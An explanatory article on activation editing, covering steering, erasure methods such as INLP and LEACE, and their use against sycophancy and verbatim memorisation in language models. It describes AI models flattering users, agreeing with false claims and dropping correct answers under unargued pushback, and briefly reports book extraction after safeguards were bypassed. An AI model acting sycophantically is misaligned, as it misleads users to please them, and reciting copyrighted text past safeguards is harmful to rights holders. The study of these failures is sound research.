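# Activation editing against sycophancy and verbatim memorisation in language models

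## What is activation editing, and what is it used against here?

Activation editing is a family of techniques that change a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers the model computes while it runs. The model's weights, which are the numbers learned during training, don't change, so switching off the edit restores the original model. Early uses included changing the sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness of a model's text. Researchers now also use it against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and verbatim memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training text word for word.

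### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a single pass through one. The model first uses a table to replace each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector goes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

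This running vector is the residual stream. The usual account of it comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Since layers only ever add to it, the stream for token $i$ after layer $l$ is the starting vector plus everything the layers have put in so far:

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{m=1}^{l}\left(\text{Attn}_i^{m} + \text{MLP}_i^{m}\right)$$

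Attn and MLP stand for the outputs of the two parts of a layer. An activation is the stream's vector at one layer for one token. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers per token, so a 100-token prompt produces about 13 million numbers in one pass.

The attention part of a layer consists of attention heads, which run in parallel. For a given token, each head assigns weights to that token and every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the given token's stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward block, processes each token's vector separately. So when a user writes "are you sure?", those words can affect the tokens of the reply only through attention heads.

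The residual stream is a convenient place to intervene because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, information stays in it until a later layer removes it. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 15, layers 16 to 32 all compute with the altered activations, and the attention heads spread the effect to later tokens. Researchers can also edit the output of an MLP block or of a single attention head before it joins the stream. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) try all three places in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. The most common kind of edit, steering, adds a multiple of a chosen vector to the activations. Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the chosen vector.

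Activation editing changes a model's computation between the input and the output. Further training instead changes the weights, which affects every use of that copy of the model. A prompt adds tokens to the input, such as "stay truthful", and their effect depends on how training has shaped the model's response to such instructions. A filter checks the text after the model has generated it, so it can stop a copied page from reaching the user but doesn't improve the model's answer. Activation editing requires access to the model's internals, so a customer who can use a model only through a chat window cannot do it.

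### The straight-line assumption

Editing a model to be less sycophantic requires some idea of which change to the 4,096 numbers in its residual stream would reduce sycophancy, and those numbers are unlabelled. Most edits rely on the assumption that some properties vary along straight lines in activation space. Under this assumption, each such property has a direction, which is a vector, and moving an activation along it increases the property while moving it back decreases it.

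Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, illustrate it with the example that made it famous, from word vectors of 2013:

$$\text{emb}(\text{queen}) \approx \text{emb}(\text{king}) + v_{\text{male}\to\text{female}}$$

Adding the same $v$ to "man" should also give "woman". This is attractive for editing because, if a vector computed from one set of examples also applies to other cases, a researcher can compute it once and add it everywhere. A later example from the survey is a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge.

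The hypothesis is false as a claim about all properties. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples. In some models, the days of the week and the months of the year lie on a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral. The weaker claim, that some properties have directions, is close to unfalsifiable, because a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the property was not one of the "some". They propose stating the hypothesis for one property, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset, and then testing it, because the answer changes with these choices. For example, researchers trained a small transformer on records of the board game Othello and then trained probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the activations) to recover the state of the board. Probes for black against white stones were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my" stones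 against "yours" reached 99%. The activations contained the information, but under a different description from the one the researchers had first tried. Anyone looking for a "sycophancy direction" also risks describing the property wrongly.

A probe may accurately detect a property in an activation even if later layers don't use that property, in which case editing along the probe's direction does nothing useful. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and only an intervention can test whether the model uses it. Theory also gives little guidance on where to intervene. The existing proofs concern the last layer, while experiments mostly find the clearest directions in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for sycophancy and five other properties worked best at layer 15. The survey lists sycophancy among the properties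 for which researchers have found linear directions, in Claude 3 Sonnet and in two smaller open models. These findings make it reasonable to try an edit on another model, but they don't guarantee that it will work.

### Forms of sycophancy

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) use "sycophancy" to mean a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all long superseded, and found sycophancy in every one. They called it "a general behavior of AI assistants".

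In **sycophantic agreement**, a model agrees with a user's false claim. For example, a user writes that they believe 18 − 12 = 5 and asks for the model's view, and the model answers 5. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), which gives this example, defines the behaviour as $y = c$ with $c \neq y^*$, where $c$ is the user's claim, $y$ is the model's answer and $y^*$ is the true answer. The paper counts a case only if the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly, since otherwise the model might just not know the answer. If the user had claimed 6 and the model had answered 6, that would be genuine agreement, though the reply would look the same apart from the digit.

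Matters of taste have no correct answer $y^*$, so Sharma and colleagues compared feedback on the same text under different prompts. They asked for feedback on an argument or a poem, then asked again with a line such as "I really like the argument" in the prompt. The feedback became warmer when the user claimed to like the text and less warm when the user claimed to dislike it.

**Capitulation** is when the model starts with the right answer and drops it when the user objects. In an example from Genadi and colleagues, the question is whether Tyrannosaurus rex lived closer in time to Stegosaurus or to humans, and the model correctly says humans. The user replies that this doesn't seem right and asks whether the model is sure. The model then apologises and switches to Stegosaurus, though the user has offered no fact or argument. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) rightly makes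 the lack of a fact or argument part of the definition, because a model should change its answer when given a good argument.

Sometimes giving way is right even without an argument. Genadi and colleagues challenged Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on its answers to factual questions, whether the answers were right or wrong:

| After the challenge | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Right answer stays right | 31% |
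| Right answer becomes wrong (capitulation) | 21% |
| Wrong answer becomes right | 11% |
| Wrong answer stays wrong | 36% |

About two in five initially correct answers were wrong after the challenge. An edit that only made the model keep its first answer would prevent those errors, but it would also lose the 11% of cases in which the challenge helped.

**Excessive praise.** Whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it and for what. In *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), "Great job" is reasonable praise for a five-year-old who solves a simple sum, but "Great work!" is excessive for an engineer who solves a similar one. The paper measures excessive praise as $\max(0, P - W)$, where $P$ is the praise in a reply and $W$ is the praise the situation warrants. $W$ is higher the more the user's contribution exceeds what would be expected of them. By this measure,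 15.1% of replies from GPT-5.4 contained excessive praise, compared with 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate also varied greatly by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 41.9% on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry.

A reply can flatter the user and still correct their mistake, but praise and agreement can also occur together. At the end of April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described as "overly flattering or agreeable". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) uses the term social sycophancy for a vaguer form, in which replies affirm the user's actions and self-image, sometimes even while rejecting the user's explicit claims. Such replies are harder to score than a wrong digit, and most tests of sycophancy have measured agreement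 or answer-flipping, so a good result on those tests may be little evidence that a model doesn't flatter.

### Verbatim memorisation and how to test for it

When the New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it attached a long exhibit showing clear cases of verbatim memorisation, in which GPT-4 was given the opening sentences of articles and continued them word for word. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) give the standard test in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*. The model is prompted with the first $k$ tokens of an $n$-token passage from its training text, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and continues by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step. If it produces $x_{k+1}, \dots, x_n$ exactly, the passage is $(n,k)$-memorised. With $n = 100$ and $k = 50$, the model must reproduce fifty tokens in a row.

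A continuation with 49 correct tokens and one wrong one fails the test, though a publisher might still object to it. A match, in turn, does not always mean that the model has stored the passage. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab describe a string of medical abbreviations and their expansions that Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, completes exactly, even though the string occurs only once in its training data. A copy of the model from before training had reached that string also completed it, because the text was predictable. The researchers argue that the test should measure what the model would produce if the passage had never been in the training data, but finding that out takes a lot of computation.

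Predictability has a standard measure, perplexity. A language model gives any text a probability, which is the product of the probabilities it gives each token after the ones before. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A model that is always certain and right has a perplexity of 1. Researchers who edit activations measure perplexity on ordinary text before and after the edit, and a rise suggests that the edit has damaged prediction in general. Perplexity is a crude measure of sycophancy, because a fluent wrong answer can have a very low perplexity.

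Perplexity is used to measure the damage an edit does, but it is also related to memorisation itself. The Stanford AI Lab group inserted chosen passages into a model's training data and found that passages with lower perplexity were more likely to be memorised. Randomly shuffling a passage's tokens made it harder to memorise for models that had already learned the syntax of the language. Recitation therefore seems to depend on the model's general language ability, and an edit that suppresses recitation may well disturb that ability too.

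### A disposition and a particular text

Sycophancy is a disposition that shows up in questions about dinosaurs, in arithmetic and in feedback on poems. A single direction might plausibly capture what these cases have in common inside the model (or a few directions, if the forms of sycophancy turn out to have separate representations). A memorised passage, by contrast, is particular content. Most models of around seven billion parameters can recite the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book, but that sentence has little in common with somebody's phone number except that both were in the training text. There is no obvious reason why a vector that blocks the sentence should also block the phone number.

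Models also rely on memorisation more for some tokens than others. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model has memorised "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Any competent model would predict "is" after "phone number"; only the digits depend on having trained on that line. To find such tokens in real text, they compare the probability the model gives each token with that from a reference model that has had less exposure to the passage. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of token positions accounted for between 30% and 89% of the model's total advantage over the reference. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab replaced activations one at a time while a model recited the Harry Potter sentence, which ends "thank you very much". They found that "thank" depended on the mention of the Dursleys in the prompt, while "much" depended only on "thank" and "very", which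 the model had just generated.

A fixed vector added at every token would therefore affect many predictions that have little to do with recitation. Zhang and colleagues apply their correction only to tokens where a probe's output for the activation passes a threshold.

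## Why did the targets widen from bias to sycophancy and memorised text?

Bias came first largely because researchers could check whether they had removed it. They already had large collections of text labelled by gender or race, so they could edit a model's vectors, train a new classifier to recover the label, and see whether it did better than guessing. Sycophancy became a practical target once researchers had thousands of labelled examples of it. Memorised text attracted much more attention after publishers sued.

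### Removing gender with repeated projections

The earliest edits changed static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues used differences such as "he" minus "she" to define a gender subspace, then removed that component from the vectors of words that ought to be neutral. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that this mostly hid the bias. Words that had leaned male still had other male-leaning words as neighbours, so the vectors still contained gender information.

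Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let the data choose the directions instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts by training a linear classifier to predict gender from a word's vector $x$. With two classes the classifier amounts to a single vector $w$, and its prediction depends only on the component of $x$ along $w$. The researchers subtract that component:

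$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

Now $w \cdot x' = 0$ for every word, so this classifier is useless. But a second classifier, trained on the edited vectors, may find gender along some other direction. The researchers remove that one too, and carry on until no new linear classifier can beat the rule of always guessing the commoner label. (A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors for which $w \cdot x = 0$, hence the name.)

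They ran 35 rounds on the vectors of words that leaned strongly male or female. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, about chance. Removing just ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones, such as "mother" minus "father", left it at 80.7%. The vectors evidently encoded gender in many ways that people hadn't thought of. But the removal was only linear, and a small neural network could still recover gender from the edited vectors 85.0% of the time. Much of the neighbour effect also survived.

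Ravfogel and colleagues also tested INLP on guessing people's professions from short online biographies, a task closer to a real decision. BERT, a Google model from 2018, turned each biography into a vector, and a classifier picked one of 28 professions. Among actual nurses, the classifier might correctly identify a larger share of the women than of the men. The fairness measure is the root mean square of these gaps across all professions. With 300 rounds of INLP, this measure fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

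A test on the whole dataset can mislead, because gender may be undetectable across all biographies but still detectable among nurses alone. The researchers therefore trained each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession. Even in 2020 they treated bias as a case study, and mentioned tense, parts of speech and topic as other properties someone might want to remove.

### LEACE and the difference between averages

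Three hundred rounds of INLP can remove three hundred dimensions, which is a lot of damage for the sake of one attribute. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) got comparable protection from one well-chosen projection where INLP had used 35. Their edit also changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less, although INLP did better on one standard test of bias.

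A theorem explains why one projection can be enough. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that linear classifiers can learn nothing about an attribute from a set of vectors if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. The "if" half follows from the form of a linear classifier's score, $w \cdot x + b$. If men's and women's biographies have the same average vector, they also get the same average score. Jensen's inequality then shows that, under any convex measure of error, the classifier can do no better than one that ignores $x$.

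Many edits would make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors and $W$ rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. $P$ picks out the part of the rescaled vector that correlates with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, that part lies along a single direction.

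Belrose and colleagues repeated the biography experiment. The baselines differ slightly between the two papers, so the comparison is rough:

| Edit to BERT's vectors | Accuracy on professions | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| INLP (Ravfogel and colleagues) | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| LEACE (Belrose and colleagues) | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, then refitting the profession classifier | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |

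In the last row, the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, and most of the gap came back. Linear classifiers could no longer detect gender across the whole dataset, but that guarantee doesn't cover each profession separately, so edited vectors can pass the classifier test and still lead to unfair predictions. INLP also refits the classifier but kept the gap low, perhaps because it trains profession by profession.

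Because LEACE changes activations so little, researchers could use it to edit every layer of a language model at once, whereas applying INLP at several layers turns a transformer's output into gibberish. Belrose and colleagues fitted their edit layer by layer, from the first to the last, since a change at one layer alters the activations at all later ones. Removing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B this way raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24, presumably in large part because it also removed other information.

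For two groups, erasure essentially removes the difference between their averages. Steering often uses the same difference as its direction, subtracting the average activation over counterexamples from the average over examples of a behaviour. The older erasure methods did not carry over directly to chatbots. Karvonen and Marks (2025) point out in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that these methods were mostly designed for one summary vector per text and plenty of labels, whereas a chatbot computes activations for every token, and labels for individual tokens are often missing. Matched examples avoid this problem when they are available.

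### Sycophancy gets its examples

Whether a reply is sycophantic depends on what the user claimed, so the reply can't be labelled on its own. In December 2022 Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, supplied the missing examples in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, using language models to write the test questions. In the sycophancy tests, a user introduces themselves, for instance by mentioning their politics, and then asks a multiple-choice question on which such a person would have a predictable view. One answer fits that view and another doesn't, so each question provides a contrast pair. *From Preference Data to Personalization* recounts that larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer, which suggested that the problem would not go away as models grew.

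Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use as part of chatbot training, was also a plausible cause of sycophancy. People choose the better of two replies, and a second model (the preference model) learns to predict their choices. Training then pushes the chatbot towards replies that the preference model scores highly, so if people prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree.

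Sharma and colleagues tested whether people prefer replies that match the user's views. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on those features predicted the human choice correctly for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but the effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6%. People also favoured truthful replies.

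The preference model behind Claude 2 gave clearer cause for worry. When a user stated a misconception, it scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Flattering feedback and the copying of users' mistakes increased during reinforcement learning, but using the same preference model to pick the best of several replies reduced both that copying and agreement with false answers. The language model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

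*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) partly clears this up by measuring 13 saved versions of models from five families. Every base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, already deferred to claims in the prompt. Capitulation was largely absent from base models but present in every version that had gone through later training. So human approval can't be the original source of deference to a claim. It may well help explain capitulation, though later training includes other things too.

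In July 2023 Nina Panickssery, who then published as Nina Rimsky, used the Anthropic questions to edit Llama 2 7B. She ran the model on each question with the sycophantic answer and again with the other answer, then averaged the differences in the residual stream at one late layer to get a vector. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model ran lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and subtracting it raised the score. The vector came from questions of opinion, so an effect on questions of fact was not guaranteed.

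That was a base model. Her follow-up post, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, tested the chat version, which Meta had trained on human feedback. She tried vectors at layers 21 to 28 of 32, and several worked. With the vector added at one layer, the model wrote that 2 + 2 = 5 was "an absolute truth". At another, it wrote that the Aztec Empire was older than Oxford University but dated the empire to the 14th century and the university to the 12th. Claude 2 and GPT-4 graded answers to 200 TruthfulQA questions, and the grades fell as the steering strength rose.

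Panickssery noted that subtracting the vector also sometimes caused factual errors, because the model became more disagreeable in general. In one case the steered model denied that all positive numbers are positive, though the unedited model got that question wrong too. She also suggested that a "high-level node" in the model controls whether it pleases the user or describes reality. The results show that later layers respond to the vector, but they are far from showing that such a node exists. A reader reasonably objected that Meta had probably never trained against obvious sycophancy, so ordinary further training might have worked just as well.

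Other researchers took up the idea anyway. By October 2023, Sharma and colleagues had listed activation steering among the possible remedies for sycophancy, and Panickssery and others soon developed it into contrastive activation addition.

Sycophancy became a public embarrassment in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and within days withdrew it and restored the earlier version. In a second post, in May, the company explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had probably weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Sharma and colleagues had described a similar mechanism before it appeared at the scale of ChatGPT. The episode came almost two years after the first steering experiments, so it can't have started this line of work, but it gave later researchers a well-known case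 to cite. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), for example, cites both of OpenAI's posts.

### Recited books and the cost of taking them out

Researchers had been measuring memorisation since at least 2019, at first mainly as a privacy risk. The New York Times's lawsuit of December 2023 turned it into a copyright problem with money at stake. The lawsuit's 127-page exhibit of recited articles contains a hundred examples. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab explain that exact wording matters because, on some readings of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a publisher has to show that the distributed text is "close to identical" to the original. Word-for-word recitation would meet that standard, whatever courts decide about the rest of the argument.

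Articles are short, and it was unclear how much of a whole book a model could reproduce. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured this in 2025, in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*. Even the largest models had not memorised most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter book and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. An average over many books would have hidden these exceptions.

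Commercial systems have also reproduced memorised text, despite their refusals and filters. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports near-verbatim recovery of 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. The figure was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. Newer models have replaced all four, but the range shows that safeguards differed greatly in practice and that some allowed nearly a whole book to be extracted.

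The most thorough way to remove a memorised book is to delete it from the training data and retrain the model, but this is far too expensive to do for every complaint. A cheaper option is unlearning, which trains the model further to make it forget particular text. The Stanford researchers tested three unlearning methods on 90 memorised passages of at least 50 tokens each. After unlearning, a model no longer continued Shakespeare's first sonnet from its opening lines, but it did when the prompt included a few more lines of the poem. Across the passages, altered prompts recovered 10 to 15 more tokens of memorised text than the original prompts did, so the methods had blocked one way of retrieving the text without removing it from the weights.

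This makes activation editing attractive. The same researchers found that the model still recites the Harry Potter opening if the prompt replaces the Dursleys with the Weasleys, or with an invented Mr and Mrs Slytherin at number twenty-one. Recitation here depends on something like "a Harry Potter family at a Privet Drive address", which middle layers compute from many different wordings. A filter for the exact prompt would miss those variants. Editing the shared representation could in principle stop recitation for all of them, though it might also interfere when a reader only wants to discuss the Dursleys.

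### Bias editing since 2025

Researchers still study bias alongside the newer targets. Some of the most careful editing experiments of the past two years address it, using tools from work on other behaviours.

Karvonen and Marks had models read real CVs and decide whom to interview. They changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant, and told the models not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero. Then the researchers added a company's name, location and culture description from its public careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and White applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Across models and conditions the gaps reached 12 points, consistently in favour of Black over White and female over male candidates. Cutting the phrases about diversity from the company text made little difference. In the biased conditions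 they examined, the models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Their edit sets the component of each activation $v$ along a race or gender direction $u$ to a neutral value $b$, halfway between the averages of the two groups:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

They applied it at every layer and every token, with directions from a separate set of artificial examples. The gaps always fell below 2.5 points and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, which can remain on a CV after an employer removes the name. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, scores fell by between 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. The choice of $b$ mattered, because setting the component to zero, as plain ablation does, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The halfway version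 came from research on why chatbots refuse requests, which began after the first work on bias editing.

Work on steering models away from bias continued in 2026. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compares steering with prompting and with LoRA, a lightweight form of further training, as ways to stop models from preferring standard English. Steering did best on every measure of bias in all six models, but the steered models still matched the dialect of an African American English text only 50% to 66% of the time. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), the researchers pick a steering strength by weighing the remaining bias against the accuracy lost, a familiar trade-off.

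*CogBias* (2026) compares social bias with three families of cognitive bias, such as errors of judgement, in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The directions for the four families were almost at right angles to one another. Probes detected the cognitive biases nearly perfectly at most layers. They were less accurate and less consistent on social bias, which researchers had targeted first because they had labels for it.

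LEACE is also still in use. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses it as the main eraser and contrasts hiding an attribute across a whole dataset with hiding it within each class of the task, the same issue as in the nurses problem from 2020.

Other researchers now steer models to detect bias. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes moving a model along gender and race directions in small steps and checking whether its decisions change. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), steering along an "expertise" direction changed how often models hired candidates, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups. In *Fair Outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a model looked fair, approving 32 of 100 applicants with White-associated names and 31 of 100 otherwise identical applicants with Black-associated names. Strong steering towards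 the Black-associated average in layers 18 to 24 then turned almost all of the 32 approvals into rejections. This shows that the direction can affect decisions, but such strong steering is weak evidence of how the unedited model treats applicants.

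## How is an edit found and applied?

To edit activations, a researcher first finds a direction, then chooses a layer, the tokens to edit and a strength. Software changes the activations while the model runs. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a model's activations average $(3, 1)$ when it gives sycophantic answers and $(1, 2)$ when it gives honest ones, and the activation to edit is $h = (4, 1)$.

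### Finding a direction

The simplest choice is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = (3,1) - (1,2) = (2,-1)$$

This vector points from honest to sycophantic, so subtracting some of it should make the answer less sycophantic. The best-known version of the method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It grew out of Panickssery's first experiments on sycophancy, and the two halves of each contrast pair differ only in the answer letter at the end. For $N$ pairs, the direction at layer $l$ is

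$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_l(p_i, c_i^{+}) - a_l(p_i, c_i^{-})\right]$$

where $a_l(p, c)$ is the activation at layer $l$ for the answer letter $c$ after question $p$, $c^{+}$ is the sycophantic answer and $c^{-}$ is the other one. Both halves of a pair contain the same question, so most of what the activations encode about its subject cancels out. An earlier method used a single pair of prompts, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the noise. It is also cheap, taking less than five minutes on one GPU.

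The answer letter doesn't cancel, because it is the one thing that differs within a pair. If the sycophantic answer were always A, $v$ would partly represent the difference between A and B, so the sycophantic answer should be A in about half the pairs. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their activations by letter, but could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) avoids the problem by making both prompts in a pair end with the same letter.

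A second way to get a direction is to train a probe and take its weights. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, did this to make LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, more truthful. They joined TruthfulQA questions to true and false answers, recorded the output $x$ of every attention head at the last token, and trained one classifier per head:

$$P(\text{true} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w\cdot x}}$$

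Moving $x$ along the learned weights $w$ raises this probability faster than moving it the same distance any other way. Many heads' classifiers did no better than chance, while the best was right 83.3% of the time on examples outside its training set. The edit changes only the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that head's output along $w$, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength.

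Steering along the mean difference worked better than steering along the probe weights. The researchers scored answers by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative, so that a model couldn't score well by always replying "I have no comment". The unedited model scored 30.5%, steering along the probe weights raised this to 34.8%, and steering along the mean difference raised it to 42.3%. Li and colleagues therefore used the mean difference in most of their experiments and kept the probes for choosing heads. The comparison isn't quite even, because they tuned the strength separately for each direction and the mean-difference edit also changed the model's predictions on ordinary text more.

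Sparse autoencoders offer a third source of directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active parts, called features. In a common design it computes

$$a = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h \approx \sum_j a_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $a_j$ is the activity of feature $j$, $d_j$ is its direction, and $W_{\text{enc}}$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned numbers. There are usually many more features than dimensions, but only a few are active at once. To steer, a researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of one $d_j$.

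In the two-number model, suppose the features are $d_1 = (1,0)$, $d_2 = (1,1)$ and $d_3 = (0,1)$, with no offset. If the sycophantic average is $2d_1 + d_2$ and the honest average is $d_2 + d_3$, the mean difference is $2d_1 - d_3$. Subtracting $v$ therefore weakens $d_1$ and strengthens $d_3$. A researcher who has reason to think only $d_1$ matters could instead subtract $3d_1$ from $h$, which gives $(1, 1)$ and does not change $d_3$. In a real model, it is hard to find out which features matter because nobody labels them in advance.

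An edit can also combine these methods. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder with 131,072 features on Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the $k$ features whose average activity differed most between examples and counterexamples, rebuilt the activations from those features, and then took the mean difference between the two groups. For sycophancy, steering succeeded on 26% of prompts, up from 16%. This is weak evidence, because the gain is only five prompts out of 50 and comes from the best of four values of $k$. The best $k$ also varied between behaviours.

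### Why a direction that classifies well may steer badly

Steering requires a direction that changes what later layers compute. This can differ from the direction that is best for a classifier, along which the two groups overlap as little as possible.

To see how they come apart, suppose the first number in the example varies a lot within both groups, with variance 4, perhaps because it also reflects the length of the reply. The second number has variance 1, and the two vary independently. If both groups follow normal distributions with this spread, the best linear classifier is the Fisher discriminant:

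$$w = \Sigma^{-1}v = \left(\tfrac{2}{4},\; \tfrac{-1}{1}\right) = (0.5, -1)$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within each group. The classifier relies mostly on the second number because it is less noisy, even though the averages differ more in the first. Subtracting $1.6w$ from the average sycophantic activation, $(3,1)$, gives $(2.2, 2.6)$, which gets the same classifier score as the average honest activation. But the first number has fallen only from 3 to 2.2, while the honest average is 1. If later layers use the first number to produce the sycophantic answer, most of the cause is still there.

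Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a range of directions between the discriminant and the mean difference:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}v$$

$I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction close to the discriminant, and a very large one gives the mean difference. (With thousands of dimensions and fewer examples, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so some $\lambda$ is necessary anyway.) To avoid rewarding a direction merely for disturbing the model more, they compared all directions at the same side effect, which they measured on a set $\mathcal{N}$ of neutral sentences:

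$$K = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{N}}\sum_{t} p_0(t \mid x)\log\frac{p_0(t \mid x)}{p_{\text{edit}}(t \mid x)}$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_{\text{edit}}$ are the probabilities of the next token $t$ without and with the edit. This is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it is zero if the edit changes none of the predictions.

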